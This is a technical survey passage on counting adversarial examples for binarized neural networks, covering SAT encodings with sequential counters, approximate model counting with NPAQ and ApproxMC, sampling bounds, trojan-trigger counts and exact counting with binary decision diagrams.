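Narodytska and colleagues turn this statement into clauses with a sequential counter, which Carsten Sinz described in 2005. It goes through the literals one by one and keeps a running total in helper variables. The helper r(i, j) is true if and only if at least j of the first i literals are true. That happens in two cases: either at least j of the first i − 1 were already true, or at least j − 1 of them were and literal i is true as well. For the neuron above and the input 011 (first bit off, the other two on), the helpers take these values:

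| Literals read so far | At least 1 true | At least 2 true |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | no | no |
| x₂ = 1 | yes | no |
| x₃ = 1 | yes | yes |

The last cell is the neuron's output. Each helper needs at most four clauses. "At most five of 100 bits" means "at least six" is false. A sequential counter expresses this with 600 helpers and at most 2,400 clauses, compared with 1.2 billion clauses without helpers.

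### A whole network, and the attack on it

Outputs of one layer are inputs of the next, so the formula for a network is the AND of the formulas for its neurons. Baluta and colleagues give a complete example with three inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. With an overbar written as NOT, and with the version of v₅ that matches their truth table, it reads:

- v₁ ⇔ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2
- v₂ ⇔ x₁ + NOT x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
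- v₃ ⇔ NOT x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₄ ⇔ x₁ + x₂ + NOT x₃ ≥ 1
- v₅ ⇔ NOT x₁ + NOT x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- y ⇔ v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 5

The sign ⇔ means "if and only if", and the sums count true literals. Each of the neurons v₂ to v₅ is off for a single input, and the output y is on only if all five hidden neurons are on.

| Input | Flips from 111 | Hidden neurons that are off | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | none | 1 |
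| 011 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | v₅ | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | v₁, v₄ | 0 |
| 010 | 2 | v₁, v₂ | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | v₁, v₃ | 0 |
| 000 | 3 | v₁ | 0 |

The network outputs 1 exactly when the third bit and at least one of the others are on. Baluta and colleagues point out that someone could tamper with the network by forcing v₂, v₃ and v₄ on permanently. This would change its parameters but not its behaviour, because v₁ is already off whenever any of those three neurons is off.

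Adding two constraints, a changed label and a noise budget, turns the network's formula into a formula for attacks. Take 111 as the original input, with reference class 1. The changed label is then NOT y. The noise budget allows at most k bits to differ from the original, so at least 3 − k of the three bits must keep their value. This is again a cardinality constraint, so the encoder can treat the budget like one more neuron that has to be on.

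The solutions are the rows of the table with y = 0 and at most k flips. The adversarial count is 1 out of 4 inputs for k = 1, 4 out of 7 for k = 2, and 5 out of 8 for k = 3.

Narodytska and colleagues work with greyscale images and limit the change to each pixel separately. Each pixel's new value must be an integer within ε of the old value and inside the valid range. Standard translations turn these conditions into clauses.

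The formulas must also compare classes, because a digit classifier has ten output neurons and predicts the class with the largest score. Suppose the last hidden layer has two outputs p and q, and the scores are p − q − 0.5 for class 1 and −p + q + 0.2 for class 2. Class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 when 2(p − q) ≥ 0.7, which is only possible if p = +1 and q = −1. The comparison therefore has the same form as a neuron, requiring at least two of the literals p and NOT q to be true. Encoding an attack only requires comparing the reference class with each other class, which takes nine comparisons for digits, because the ranking among the other classes doesn't matter.

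The 2018 encoding assumes that no two scores are equal. If two classes tied for first place, its constraints would require two different labels at once, which no assignment can satisfy, so the formula would exclude that input. A search for one attack usually still succeeds without it, but a count comes out wrong. An encoder built for counting must follow the network's tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the class with the lower number.

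### The first experiments

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100, on MNIST's handwritten digits and on two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographs behind the digits. Accuracy was 95.7% on the plain digits and about 70% on the variants. For 200 correctly classified images from each set, they asked whether changing each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels could change the network's label, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

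The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. Most of these variables are helpers from the sequential counters. A neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 needs up to 20,000 helper variables, so a layer of 100 such neurons can need two million before any simplification.

On plain digits with a budget of one grey level, a standard SAT solver settled 180 of the 200 images, and an integer-programming solver settled 130. A third method cut the formula in two after the first layer. One solver proposed outputs for the first layer, and another checked whether the rest of the network could turn them into a wrong label. If not, the method excluded every first-layer output that failed for the same reason. It settled 171 images in less than half the average time. On digits with photographs it did best of the three, or equal best:

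| Budget (grey levels) | No attack exists | Attack found | Not settled in 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

The middle column follows from the published totals.

The solver first tried to change only the half of the pixels that most influenced the network, and turned to the full image only if that failed. This helps a search for one attack and loses nothing, but a count has to cover every pixel from the start.

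The other feature is that the networks begin by turning each grey pixel into a bit. Only pixels whose value lies close to the switching point can change their bit. If there are 20 of them, the rest of the network receives at most 2^20 different inputs, about a million, however many grey images the budget allows, and these would be easy to enumerate. But one bit pattern can stand for many grey images. If a pixel can take three grey values, one giving a 0 and two giving a 1, a pattern with a 1 in that place stands for twice as many images as the same pattern with a 0. To count adversarial images, one has to multiply together the number of grey values that produce each bit of an adversarial pattern, then add up these products over all adversarial patterns. Pixels that cannot change their bit multiply the count and the size of the perturbation set by the same factor, so they don't affect the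 adversarial fraction.

### Listing attacks one at a time

The simplest way to count attacks with a SAT solver is to run it repeatedly, each time adding a clause that forbids the input it just found. In the example with k = 3, the solver may first return 110. The clause (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) rules out only 110. After four more attacks and four more clauses, the sixth call shows that the formula has no solution, so the count is 5.

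The forbidding clause should include only the input bits. If it also included the helper variables, it would have one term for every variable in the formula, and the solver could return the same input again whenever a helper variable could take a different value for that input.

This method needs N + 1 calls to list N attacks, and each attack found adds a clause to the formula. Baluta and colleagues' network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has an estimated average of 16.8 million attacks per image at exactly five flips. At one millisecond per call, which would be fast for formulas of this size, listing them takes 4.7 hours, and by the end the added clauses outnumber the original ones. Trying all 79 million inputs takes 79 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Listing is faster when attacks are rare and the perturbation set is large. If only 50 of the 1.9 × 10^13 inputs within ten flips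 of a 100-bit image fool the network, listing them takes 51 calls, while trying every input would take 225 days. The last call may be by far the slowest, though, because it has to prove that no attacks remain.

If an attack uses the whole budget of five flips, the extra clause only has to forbid flipping those five bits together, since any other input with all five flipped would be over the budget. The clause then has five literals instead of 100. When attacks look random, nearly all of them use the whole budget, so most of the extra clauses can be this short, but this doesn't reduce the number of solver calls.

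Without the last call, the list gives only a lower bound on the count. No such call is possible with the method in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, where Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) look for attacks on small BNNs that tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. They rewrite the search as minimizing a quadratic function of bits. They then simulate a chip, of a type known as an Ising machine, that lowers this function step by step and uses noise in its memory cells to avoid getting stuck. A run may end in a state that breaks some of the constraints, so they extract the changed input, run the network on it and keep it if the label has changed. They also record which changes they have already seen, so that the attacks they collect are distinct.

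Vadlamani and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem. For one network with 63 input bits and a budget of 16 flips, 994 of the simulated chip's samples were successful attacks when the original label was 0, and 53 when it was 1. Simulated annealing, a standard software method for the same search, got 526 and 197. These counts include repeats and depend heavily on the search method. The perturbation set has about 5.4 × 10^14 members, so even 2,000 distinct attacks would be about one in 270 billion of it, and no number of further samples would prove that the list is complete. They don't claim otherwise, since they want to show that a network is not robust, and one attack is enough for that.

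The number of repeats could be used to estimate the total if every attack were equally likely to turn up, much as biologists estimate a fish population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. But a search that prefers low values of its objective function finds some attacks much more often than others, so the estimate would usually be too low. Vadlamani and colleagues describe checking whether the label changes, but their samples may violate constraints, so anyone using the list as a lower bound should also check that each change stays within the budget.

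### Why helper variables can inflate a count

A model counter can often count solutions without listing them one by one. But the solutions of an encoded network include values for helper variables, so a plain count is correct only if each adversarial input appears in exactly one solution.

Encoders written for yes/no questions often save clauses by keeping only one direction of each "if and only if". In the three-input network, a search for y = 0 still gives correct answers with only these directions: if a hidden neuron is off, its condition fails, and if y is off, at least one hidden neuron is off. In every solution, at least one condition fails, so the input is an attack. However, a neuron can now be on even when its condition fails.

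For the input 001, the conditions of v₁ and v₄ both fail. The formula now allows v₁ off, v₄ off, or both, so the same input appears three times. With k = 3, the full list is:

| Attack | Conditions that fail | Times it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | v₅ | 1 |
| 001 | v₁, v₄ | 3 |
| 010 | v₁, v₂ | 3 |
| 100 | v₁, v₃ | 3 |
| 000 | v₁ | 1 |

A plain model counter would return 11 instead of 5. In a real network with thousands of helper variables, the overcount can be enormous, because each one that is free to take either value doubles the number of assignments.

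Baluta and colleagues show the same effect in the sorting circuits they use in place of sequential counters. These circuits output a neuron's literals in order, the true ones first, so "at least c" means that output c is true. The smallest circuit has two inputs, and setting its second output to true should mean that x₁ and x₃ are both on. Only one input satisfies this, but the formula has two solutions because the first output can be either true or false.

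Dropping the other direction causes a worse error. Suppose the formula only requires a neuron's condition to hold when the neuron is on. Then any neuron may be off even when its condition holds, so y may be off for any input. All eight inputs, including the original 111, would count as attacks. Ignoring the helpers would not fix the count, because the formula now accepts inputs that are not attacks. In deeper networks, one neuron usually feeds some later neurons with weight +1 and others with weight −1, so a wrong "off" is as harmful as a wrong "on", and the encoder generally has to keep both directions.

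### Encodings that preserve the count

Baluta and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let F be the original condition on the input bits and G its encoding, which has additional helper variables. G is count-preserving if two things hold:

- every solution of F can be extended, by some choice of helper values, to a solution of G;
- every solution of G, with the helpers deleted, is a solution of F.

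They call this "equi-witnessable". The first condition ensures that no attack is lost, and the second ensures that no false attack is added. Together they imply that the number of distinct input settings among the solutions of G equals the number of solutions of F.

The definition of a count-preserving encoding permits repeats, so the one-directional encoding in the table with 11 entries qualifies, provided that the counter counts distinct inputs. "If and only if" definitions remove the repeats. Once the input bits have values, these definitions determine each running total and neuron output in turn, layer by layer, up to the label. Each input therefore has exactly one setting of the helper variables, and a plain count equals a count of distinct inputs. Narodytska and colleagues defined their sequential counters and neurons this way, so apart from ties, their formulas can go straight into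 a model counter.

Baluta and colleagues also prove that one can encode the parts of a formula separately. If G₁ preserves the count of F₁ and G₂ preserves the count of F₂, then G₁ AND G₂ preserves the count of F₁ AND F₂, as long as the two encodings share no helpers. An encoder can therefore treat the neurons, the noise budget and the changed label one at a time. The condition on helpers is necessary. The previous section replaced (p OR q) by (p OR h) AND (NOT h OR q). Encoding (r OR s) in the same way with the same h produces a formula that rejects the setting with p and s true and q and r false, because the first pair of clauses forces h to be false and the second forces it to be true. Using a separate helper for each restores this solution.

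### How a projected count works

A simple projected counter counts distinct input settings by picking an input bit, counting the settings with that bit off and with it on, and adding the two numbers. It repeats this within each half until the remaining conditions no longer depend on the input bits that are left. If some setting of the helper variables then satisfies those conditions, the branch contributes 2^k, where k is the number of input bits left. Otherwise, it contributes 0.

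In the three-input network around 111, with k = 3, the counter might set x₃ first and x₁ second:

| x₃ | x₁ | What follows | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | v₁ is off for both values of x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₂ off turns v₁ off, x₂ on turns v₅ off | 2 |
| on | off | y is off only if x₂ is off | 1 |
| on | on | y is on for both values of x₂ | 0 |

The total is 5. The first row counts two inputs in one step, and the last row dismisses two. This saves almost no work with three bits, but if 40 bits are still free when the label is settled, one step counts 2^40 inputs, about a trillion. Counters also save work when the remaining formula splits into parts that share no variables, because they can count each part once and multiply the counts. Many store the results for formulas they have already processed.

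The formula for an ordinary BNN rarely splits into independent pieces early in the search, because each neuron in the first layer depends on every input bit. The noise budget also links the input bits, since each flip leaves fewer for the others.

Projection also adds work, because the counter must check in many branches whether an input setting extends to a full solution, which in general is itself a SAT problem. With "if and only if" definitions, this check takes little computation once all input bits are set, because it amounts to running the network. Such definitions also let the counter do without projection and branch on hidden neurons, which may split the formula better than any input bit does. Projection restricts branching to the inputs but allows shorter encodings with free helpers. Baluta and colleagues chose sorting circuits and projection, and gave the resulting formula to an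 approximate counter. Later tools keep the cardinality constraints as they are and so avoid most of the helpers.

### Who counted first

Benamira and colleagues credit a 2019 paper with answering how many adversarial attacks exist for a given BNN, image and noise level. The paper they cite, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, instead tests explanations produced by a program called ANCHOR. For a single prediction, ANCHOR looks for a rule based on a few input features that is supposed to guarantee the prediction almost regardless of the other features. Because ANCHOR searches heuristically, a rule may be less reliable than it looks. The 2019 paper encodes the trained model and the rule as one formula, then uses an approximate model counter to estimate how many inputs support the explanation.

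This is close to an adversarial count, but it covers a different set of inputs. In the three-input network, suppose the explanation for the label of 111 is "the third bit is on". Four inputs fit that rule (001, 011, 101 and 111), and the network gives all of them the label 1 except 001, so one in four contradicts the explanation. The adversarial fraction for k = 1 is also one in four, but there the adversarial example is 110, which is one flip from 111 and doesn't fit the rule. The input 001 is two flips away, so it falls outside the adversarial count.

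A rule of this kind fixes some features and leaves the others free. It can be read as a noise budget that limits which bits may change instead of how many, and in that sense the credit is defensible. But the rule does not limit the size of the change, which is what "noise level" normally means.

Baluta and colleagues count over the same kind of set when they study trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network. In their small example, the trigger is that the third bit is on, and the attacker wants the label 0. The original network gives this label to one of the four inputs with the trigger. If the attacker removes x₂ from the condition of v₁, so that v₁ requires both x₁ and x₃, the number rises to two because 011 also gets the label 0. The adversarial count around 111 rises too, from 1 to 2 for k = 1.

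In robustness experiments also published in 2019, Baluta and colleagues fixed a BNN, an image and a number of flipped bits, and estimated how many of the allowed inputs get a different label. This is the question that Benamira and colleagues describe. These are probably the first published counts of adversarial examples in the sense used here. The two 2019 papers share an author, Kuldeep Meel, who works on approximate model counters, and both report estimates, not exact counts.

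## 2019: approximate counts with a proven error bound

Baluta and colleagues estimated the adversarial count rather than computing it exactly, although their formulas preserve it. Their tool, NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), passes each formula to ApproxMC, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. They explain that they estimated because exact counting is #P-hard and approximate counters had recently become practical. With NPAQ's default settings of τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, if the true count is 1,000, the estimate falls between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80%.

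### Counting by random halving

Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi introduced ApproxMC in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). The program divides the solutions into cells of roughly equal size, lists the solutions in one cell, and multiplies that count by the number of cells.

It divides them with random XOR constraints. Each constraint includes each input bit with probability one half and requires the number of included bits that are on to be odd or even, also chosen with equal probability. Each solution has a one-in-two chance of meeting a constraint, so after m constraints about one in 2^m remains. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces the idea to Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution.

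Network B from the first section has five input bits, all off, and its ten adversarial examples at k = 2 are the inputs with exactly two bits on. Suppose the program may list at most three solutions. The SAT solver finds four adversarial examples, so the program needs smaller cells. The first random constraint requires an odd number of bits 1, 2 and 4 to be on, which leaves six examples, still too many: 1+3, 1+5, 2+3, 2+5, 3+4 and 4+5. The second constraint requires an even number of bits 2 and 3 to be on, which leaves 1+5, 2+3 and 4+5. The solver lists these three and proves that there is no fourth, and the program returns 3 × 2² = 12.

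If the coins for odd and even had fallen differently, the program would have looked at another cell:

| Bits 1, 2 and 4 | Bits 2 and 3 | Examples in the cell | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd | even | 3 | 12 |
| odd | odd | 3 | 12 |
| even | odd | 3 | 12 |
| even | even | 1 | 4 |

The four estimates average 10, the true count, but an estimate of 4 falls outside the range that τ = 0.8 allows (5.6 to 18). ApproxMC therefore repeats the procedure with new constraints and returns the median, which falls outside the range only if about half or more of the rounds do. If each round had a one-in-four chance of missing the range, the median of nine rounds would miss it less than 5% of the time.

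The real program lists the solutions in larger cells, because the counts in small cells vary too much. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit as 9.84 × (1 + τ/(1 + τ)) × (1 + 1/τ)², which is about 72 solutions for τ = 0.8. Whether one solution lands in the chosen cell is independent of whether another does, so the count in a cell that holds 36 solutions on average has a standard deviation of at most 6. The estimate misses the allowed range only if the count differs from 36 by more than 16, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of that is at most (6/16)², about 14%. The full proof is harder, because the program checks the cells before it settles on the number of constraints. The 2013 version runs 35 × log₂(3/δ) rounds, which is 137 for δ = 0.2.

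If a formula has fewer solutions than the limit, ApproxMC lists them all before it adds any constraint, so at NPAQ's settings any adversarial count below 72, including zero, is exact. The constraints contain only input bits, so copies of an input that differ only in their helper variables land in the same cell.

The running time depends on how many solver calls are needed and how hard each one is. Baluta and colleagues write that the number of calls depends only on δ, but listing a larger cell takes more calls, and Tan and colleagues give the number as proportional to log n × log(1/δ) / τ² for n input bits. The solver also has to handle long XORs. A random XOR over a 100-bit image includes about 50 bits, and writing it without helper variables would take 2^49 clauses. ApproxMC relies on a SAT solver that handles XORs directly. Shorter XORs would be easier to handle, but *Closing the Gap Between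 Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) points out that the way a program generates its constraints affects the quality of the estimate.

A proven error bound holds only if the program follows the proof. Tan and colleagues checked the proof by machine and built a checker for individual runs. Under the same time and memory limits as the counter, the checker fully certified 84.7% of the instances that came with a certificate. It assumes that the random bits are truly random. They also found a bug in the solver's handling of XORs, a slight bias in the sampling of random bits, an infinite loop on certain random seeds and minor flaws in the published analysis. They have fixed all of these, but NPAQ's estimates predate the fixes.

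### What NPAQ counted

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 BNNs and derived 1,056 formulas from them. Their preprint gives the networks 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. The published version gives 4,692 to 53,010, because it includes four batch normalization constants for each hidden neuron and lists the smaller networks for income data separately. The published totals break down as follows:

| Question | Networks | Formulas | Unsolved after 24 hours |
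|---|---|---|---|
| How many inputs within k flips fool a plain network? | 4 | 480 | 26 |
| How many fool a network hardened against attacks? | 16 | 480 | 0 |
| How many inputs with a trojan trigger get the attacker's class? | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| How often does changing one sensitive feature change a predicted income? | 4 | 36 | 0 |

With one 2.5 GHz processor core and 4 GB of memory per formula, NPAQ solved 1,025 formulas (97.1%) within 24 hours and 93.2% within 12. The formulas had up to about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, but writing them took at most a minute per network, so nearly all the time went into counting.

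The robustness questions concern the 10 × 10 digit images, 30 per network. The table repeats the average counts for the one-layer network and adds those for the other three. It also gives each count as a share of the inputs at that distance, and the number of unsolved images where there were any.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
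| 100 | 76% | 561 (11.1%) | 26,631 (16.5%) | 685,415 (17.5%) | 16,765,457 (22.3%) |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 789 (15.6%) | 35,156 (21.7%) | 928,964 (23.7%) | 21,011,934 (27.9%) |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 518 (10.3%) | 24,015 (14.9%) | 638,530 (16.3%) | 18,096,758 (24.0%), 4 unsolved |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 664 (13.1%) | 25,917 (16.0%), 1 unsolved | 830,129 (21.2%), 4 unsolved | 29,138,314 (38.7%), 17 unsolved |

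Baluta and colleagues conclude that the network with a single hidden layer has the fewest adversarial inputs. But in their results, the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons has fewer at every distance except five flips, where four of its images are missing. The largest network's 38.7% is based on only 13 images, so it is hard to compare with the other values in its column.

NPAQ's running time depended little on the number of solutions. It solved 91 of the 96 trojan and income formulas, whose input spaces contain 2^96 and 2^66 inputs respectively. But 26 of its 31 failures were robustness formulas with at most about 75 million candidate inputs each, few enough to try one by one.

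The estimates are probably much more accurate than the bound guarantees. When Baluta and colleagues lowered τ from 0.8 to 0.1 for three income questions, the counts changed by at most about 10%. The running time rose from 16–20 minutes to 3–9 hours, a 16-fold increase on average, close to the 18-fold increase in the number of solutions a cell may hold. When they also lowered δ to 0.01, two of the questions took about 15 hours and the third exceeded the 24-hour limit.

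One trojan result shows how the method works. The paper reports that 70.31% of the inputs with a certain trigger get the attacker's class. That is 45/64, the value the method gives when it finds 45 solutions in a cell after 90 constraints, since 45 × 2^90 is 45/64 of 2^96.

### Did the defences help?

Both defences that Baluta and colleagues tested use the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes an input in the direction that most quickly raises the network's error. Here the attack could flip at most two bits. Defence 1 creates all the examples in advance and adds them to the training images. Defence 2 creates them during retraining and replaces half of each batch with them. The table shows the average adversarial count within two flips after one and five epochs (passes through the training data).

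| Hidden layers | Plain | Defence 1, epoch 1 | Defence 1, epoch 5 | Defence 2, epoch 1 | Defence 2, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The plain network did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, and the paper takes this as support for an earlier suggestion that plain BNNs are more robust than hardened ones. The evidence is weak, because a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 16 tosses about 10% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, since each plain network appears in four of them. The error bound is too loose to establish a difference within any pair. Two estimates of the same number, each within a factor of 1.8, can differ by a factor of 3.24, and the largest ratio in the table is 1.86. The larger differences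 are probably real, given how little the income counts moved with τ, but the table supports little beyond the conclusion that neither defence reliably reduced the number of attacks.

### When random sampling is enough

Random sampling is the obvious alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ) / (2a²) random inputs are enough to put the measured fraction within a of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, which gives the earlier figure of 26,500 inputs for an error of one percentage point. Baluta and colleagues reject sampling because a relative guarantee for rare events would need far too many samples.

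But adversarial inputs were not that rare in any of the paper's measurements. A sample gives the same guarantee as NPAQ's default settings if it contains about eight adversarial inputs on average. If 10% of inputs are adversarial, that takes about 80 random inputs. The smallest non-zero percentage in the paper's tables is 0.15%, which takes about 5,300. Since nobody knows the fraction in advance, a program would keep sampling until it had found enough adversarial inputs. On networks this small, that takes well under a second.

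If the fraction is 10^-9, sampling needs about eight billion inputs to get eight hits. At a million inputs per second, that takes a little over two hours, which is feasible for a small network. At 10^-12 it takes three months. Below roughly that level, a relative guarantee is worth the extra computation, provided that the perturbation set is too large to enumerate and the formula is small enough for the solver.

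NPAQ is also worth running when the question is whether the count is zero. Sampling can only bound the count. If 4.6 million random inputs produce no hit, we can be 99% confident that the fraction is below one in a million. One of the paper's income results reports that, for the network with a single hidden layer, 0.00% of cases move in one of the two directions when "married" is changed to "divorced". With 2^66 inputs, that rounded percentage could mean none at all or a million billion, and NPAQ can distinguish the two.

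Special sampling methods can estimate the probability of much rarer events. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb and others, 2018) uses multi-level splitting, which scores each input by how close it comes to fooling the network and then multiplies the probabilities of moving from one score level to the next. Nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give 10^-9, and a moderate sample is enough to measure each step. Baluta and colleagues object that the method has no proven error bound. A year later, three of them used sampling themselves in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020). It presents PROVERO, which runs tests on a network and guarantees that a stated probabilistic property holds, without access to the network's weights. PROVERO certified networks on which existing verifiers had been inconclusive.

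### An attacker needs only one

The main objection to counting adversarial examples is that an attacker needs only one. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended networks, therefore uses robust accuracy, which *Adversarial Frontiers* still treats as the standard measure in 2026. A defence that removes 99% of the adversarial examples around every image doesn't improve robust accuracy, because an attacker can still use the remaining 1%.

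Baluta and colleagues reply that some adversarial inputs are normal in any trained network and that what matters is their number, a point Yang and colleagues later repeated. Baluta and colleagues add that designers claim only that their networks are right with high probability. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes a theorem by Shafahi and others that supports the claim that such inputs are to be expected. The theorem concerns inputs in a high-dimensional cube. If no class is too concentrated in one place, then as the number of dimensions grows, it becomes almost certain that a random input is either misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a network in which the set of images assigned to one class has about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, so nearly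 every image lies close to that set.

Adversarial examples can be harmful even though they are normal, and how much their number matters depends on who picks the input. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, the noise budget limits the straight-line distance to ε, and the boundary between two classes is flat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the share of allowed perturbations that cross a boundary at distance v as about 1 − Φ(v√d/ε), where d is the number of values and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the boundary is a tenth of the budget away, about one random perturbation in 67 million crosses it. If it is half the budget away, the approximation breaks down, and an exact calculation gives a share below 10^-190. Someone who knows the network's gradient can cross either boundary in a single step.

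The count matters to an attacker who can't compute or estimate a gradient. If the attacker flips five random pixels and looks only at the resulting label, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by the fraction of such flips that the network gets wrong, which is four or five for the one-layer network above. The count also matters to an attacker who controls a perturbation only roughly, such as someone who puts a sticker on a road sign. Against an attacker with full access to the network, the objection holds, and the count adds nothing to a proof that an adversarial example exists.

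### How dense adversarial examples are in full-size networks

No exact counter or hashing method can handle a standard image network at the usual noise budgets, and random sampling finds no adversarial examples. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) instead measures how many input values an attack must control. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they let each of the 3,072 values move by up to 8/255. They first set every value to its allowed maximum or minimum at random, then let the attack reset a growing number of them, taken in random order, until it succeeds. They call the average number it needs adversarial sparsity, and average over 100 random starts for each image and over 1,000 images for which an attack exists.

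| Network | Images on which the attack fails | Values the attack must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 57 |
| Undefended, images compressed as JPEG first | 0% | 81 |
| Trained on adversarial examples (one attack step) | 40% | 229 |
| Trained on adversarial examples (several attack steps) | 47% | 277 |
| Trained on adversarial examples, much larger network | 66% | 202 |

To fool the undefended network, then, the attack can leave 3,015 values at random extremes and choose only the remaining 57.

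If the adversarial examples were scattered evenly, these numbers would give their density. With s values to choose, an attack can reach 2^s inputs, so it typically succeeds once about one input in 2^s is adversarial. Olivier and Raj derive this relationship under the same assumption. The density would be about one in 10^17 for the undefended network and about one in 10^83 for the one with a value of 277. JPEG compression would have removed all but one in 18 million of the adversarial examples, yet the attack still succeeded on every image. Olivier and Raj take this to mean that the defence gives partial protection and might work well in combination with another, though anyone who cares only about worst cases would conclude that the count is irrelevant.

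In the table, the larger network resists attacks on more images, but an attacker needs less freedom to fool it on the rest. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training mostly protects images that already had few adversarial examples, which leaves those with the most in the average.

The densities are unreliable because real adversarial examples are not scattered evenly. Olivier and Raj give the example of a network that fails whenever one pixel is increased, so that half of the extreme inputs are adversarial. Half of the random starts succeed at once, and the others succeed only when the search reaches that pixel, after about 1,536 values on average. The measure is therefore about 768, higher than for any defended network in the table, and the formula would turn it into a density of 10^-231 instead of one half. The attack may also miss adversarial examples, which makes a network look more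 robust than it is. The measure is useful for comparing similar networks, but it can't replace a count.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also combines attacks with random sampling. It draws random points and uses an attack to test whether a decision boundary lies within ε of each one, which gives a bound on the share of inputs that have an adversarial example nearby. This again tests whether an adversarial example exists, but for many inputs instead of one.

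### Are all perturbed inputs equally likely?

A count is most useful when changes to the input are accidental rather than made by an attacker. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure for such cases. The adversarial fraction has a weakness here too, because it weights every input in the perturbation set equally.

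The published counts show roughly how much this matters for the faulty channel from the first section, which flips each of 100 bits with a probability of 1%. For the network with one hidden layer, weighting the counts at each distance by how often that distance occurs gives an error rate of 3.4% if no single flip fools the network, and about 7.5% if single flips fool it as often as double flips do. The unweighted fraction, about 22%, is therefore three to six times too high. Testing the 100 inputs per image that are exactly one flip away would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

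The trojan experiments show a larger gap. One network assigned the attacker's class to 77.7% of the test images that carried the trigger, but to only 0.19% of all 2^96 inputs with the trigger. Baluta and colleagues conclude that such an attack fails on most inputs outside the test distribution. But nearly all of those inputs are random patterns of black and white pixels that no one would submit to a digit classifier, so these failures matter little to the attacker. The income counts have a similar weakness, because they give equal weight to every combination of age, education, occupation and working hours, even those that no one has. Weighted counts would correct both problems, but they would require a realistic distribution of images or people.

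## 2019 to 2023: exact counts from decision diagrams

NPAQ takes about a minute to write its formula and then hours to count. Other researchers instead put most of the time into building a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents exactly which inputs a network assigns to a class. A program can then count those inputs in a single pass over the graph.

### Counting on a diagram

A BDD tests the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Each node tests one bit and has two edges, one for "on" and one for "off". An edge leads either to a node that tests a later bit or to one of two end points, "yes" and "no". To keep the graph small, the program merges nodes that test the same bit and have the same "on" and "off" destinations, and it removes any node whose two edges lead to the same place.

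Network B from the first section outputs class 1 when at least two of its five input bits are on. A full decision tree that tests the bits one at a time has 31 nodes. But after each test, only the number of bits on so far matters, so paths with the same number can merge. Paths with two bits on go straight to "yes", and eight nodes remain. For each node, the table gives the number of ways to set that node's bit and the later ones so that the network outputs class 1.

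| Bit tested | No bit on so far | One bit on so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (already "no") | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 15 |
| 1 | 26 | |

The program works backward from the last bit. If one of the first four bits is on, only switching on bit 5 leads to "yes", so the count is 1. One step earlier, with one of the first three bits on, switching on bit 4 leads to "yes" for both values of bit 5, which adds 2. Leaving bit 4 off leads to the node just counted, which adds 1, for a total of 3. Repeating this back to the first node gives a count of 26, so the network puts 26 of the 32 inputs in class 1.

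A decision diagram for "at least c of n literals" has c × (n − c + 1) nodes, regardless of the order in which it tests the literals. For a neuron with 100 inputs, that is at most 2,550 nodes.

The noise budget is also a cardinality constraint. For five bits, the diagram for "at most two bits on" has nine nodes. For 100 bits and k = 5, a diagram of 570 nodes represents all 79,375,496 inputs in the perturbation set. To intersect the budget with the network, the program walks down both diagrams in step and creates a node for each pair of nodes it reaches. The result has at most as many nodes as the product of the two sizes, which is 72 for network B. After merging, 11 nodes remain, and counting on them gives 10 adversarial examples, the same count as in the first section.

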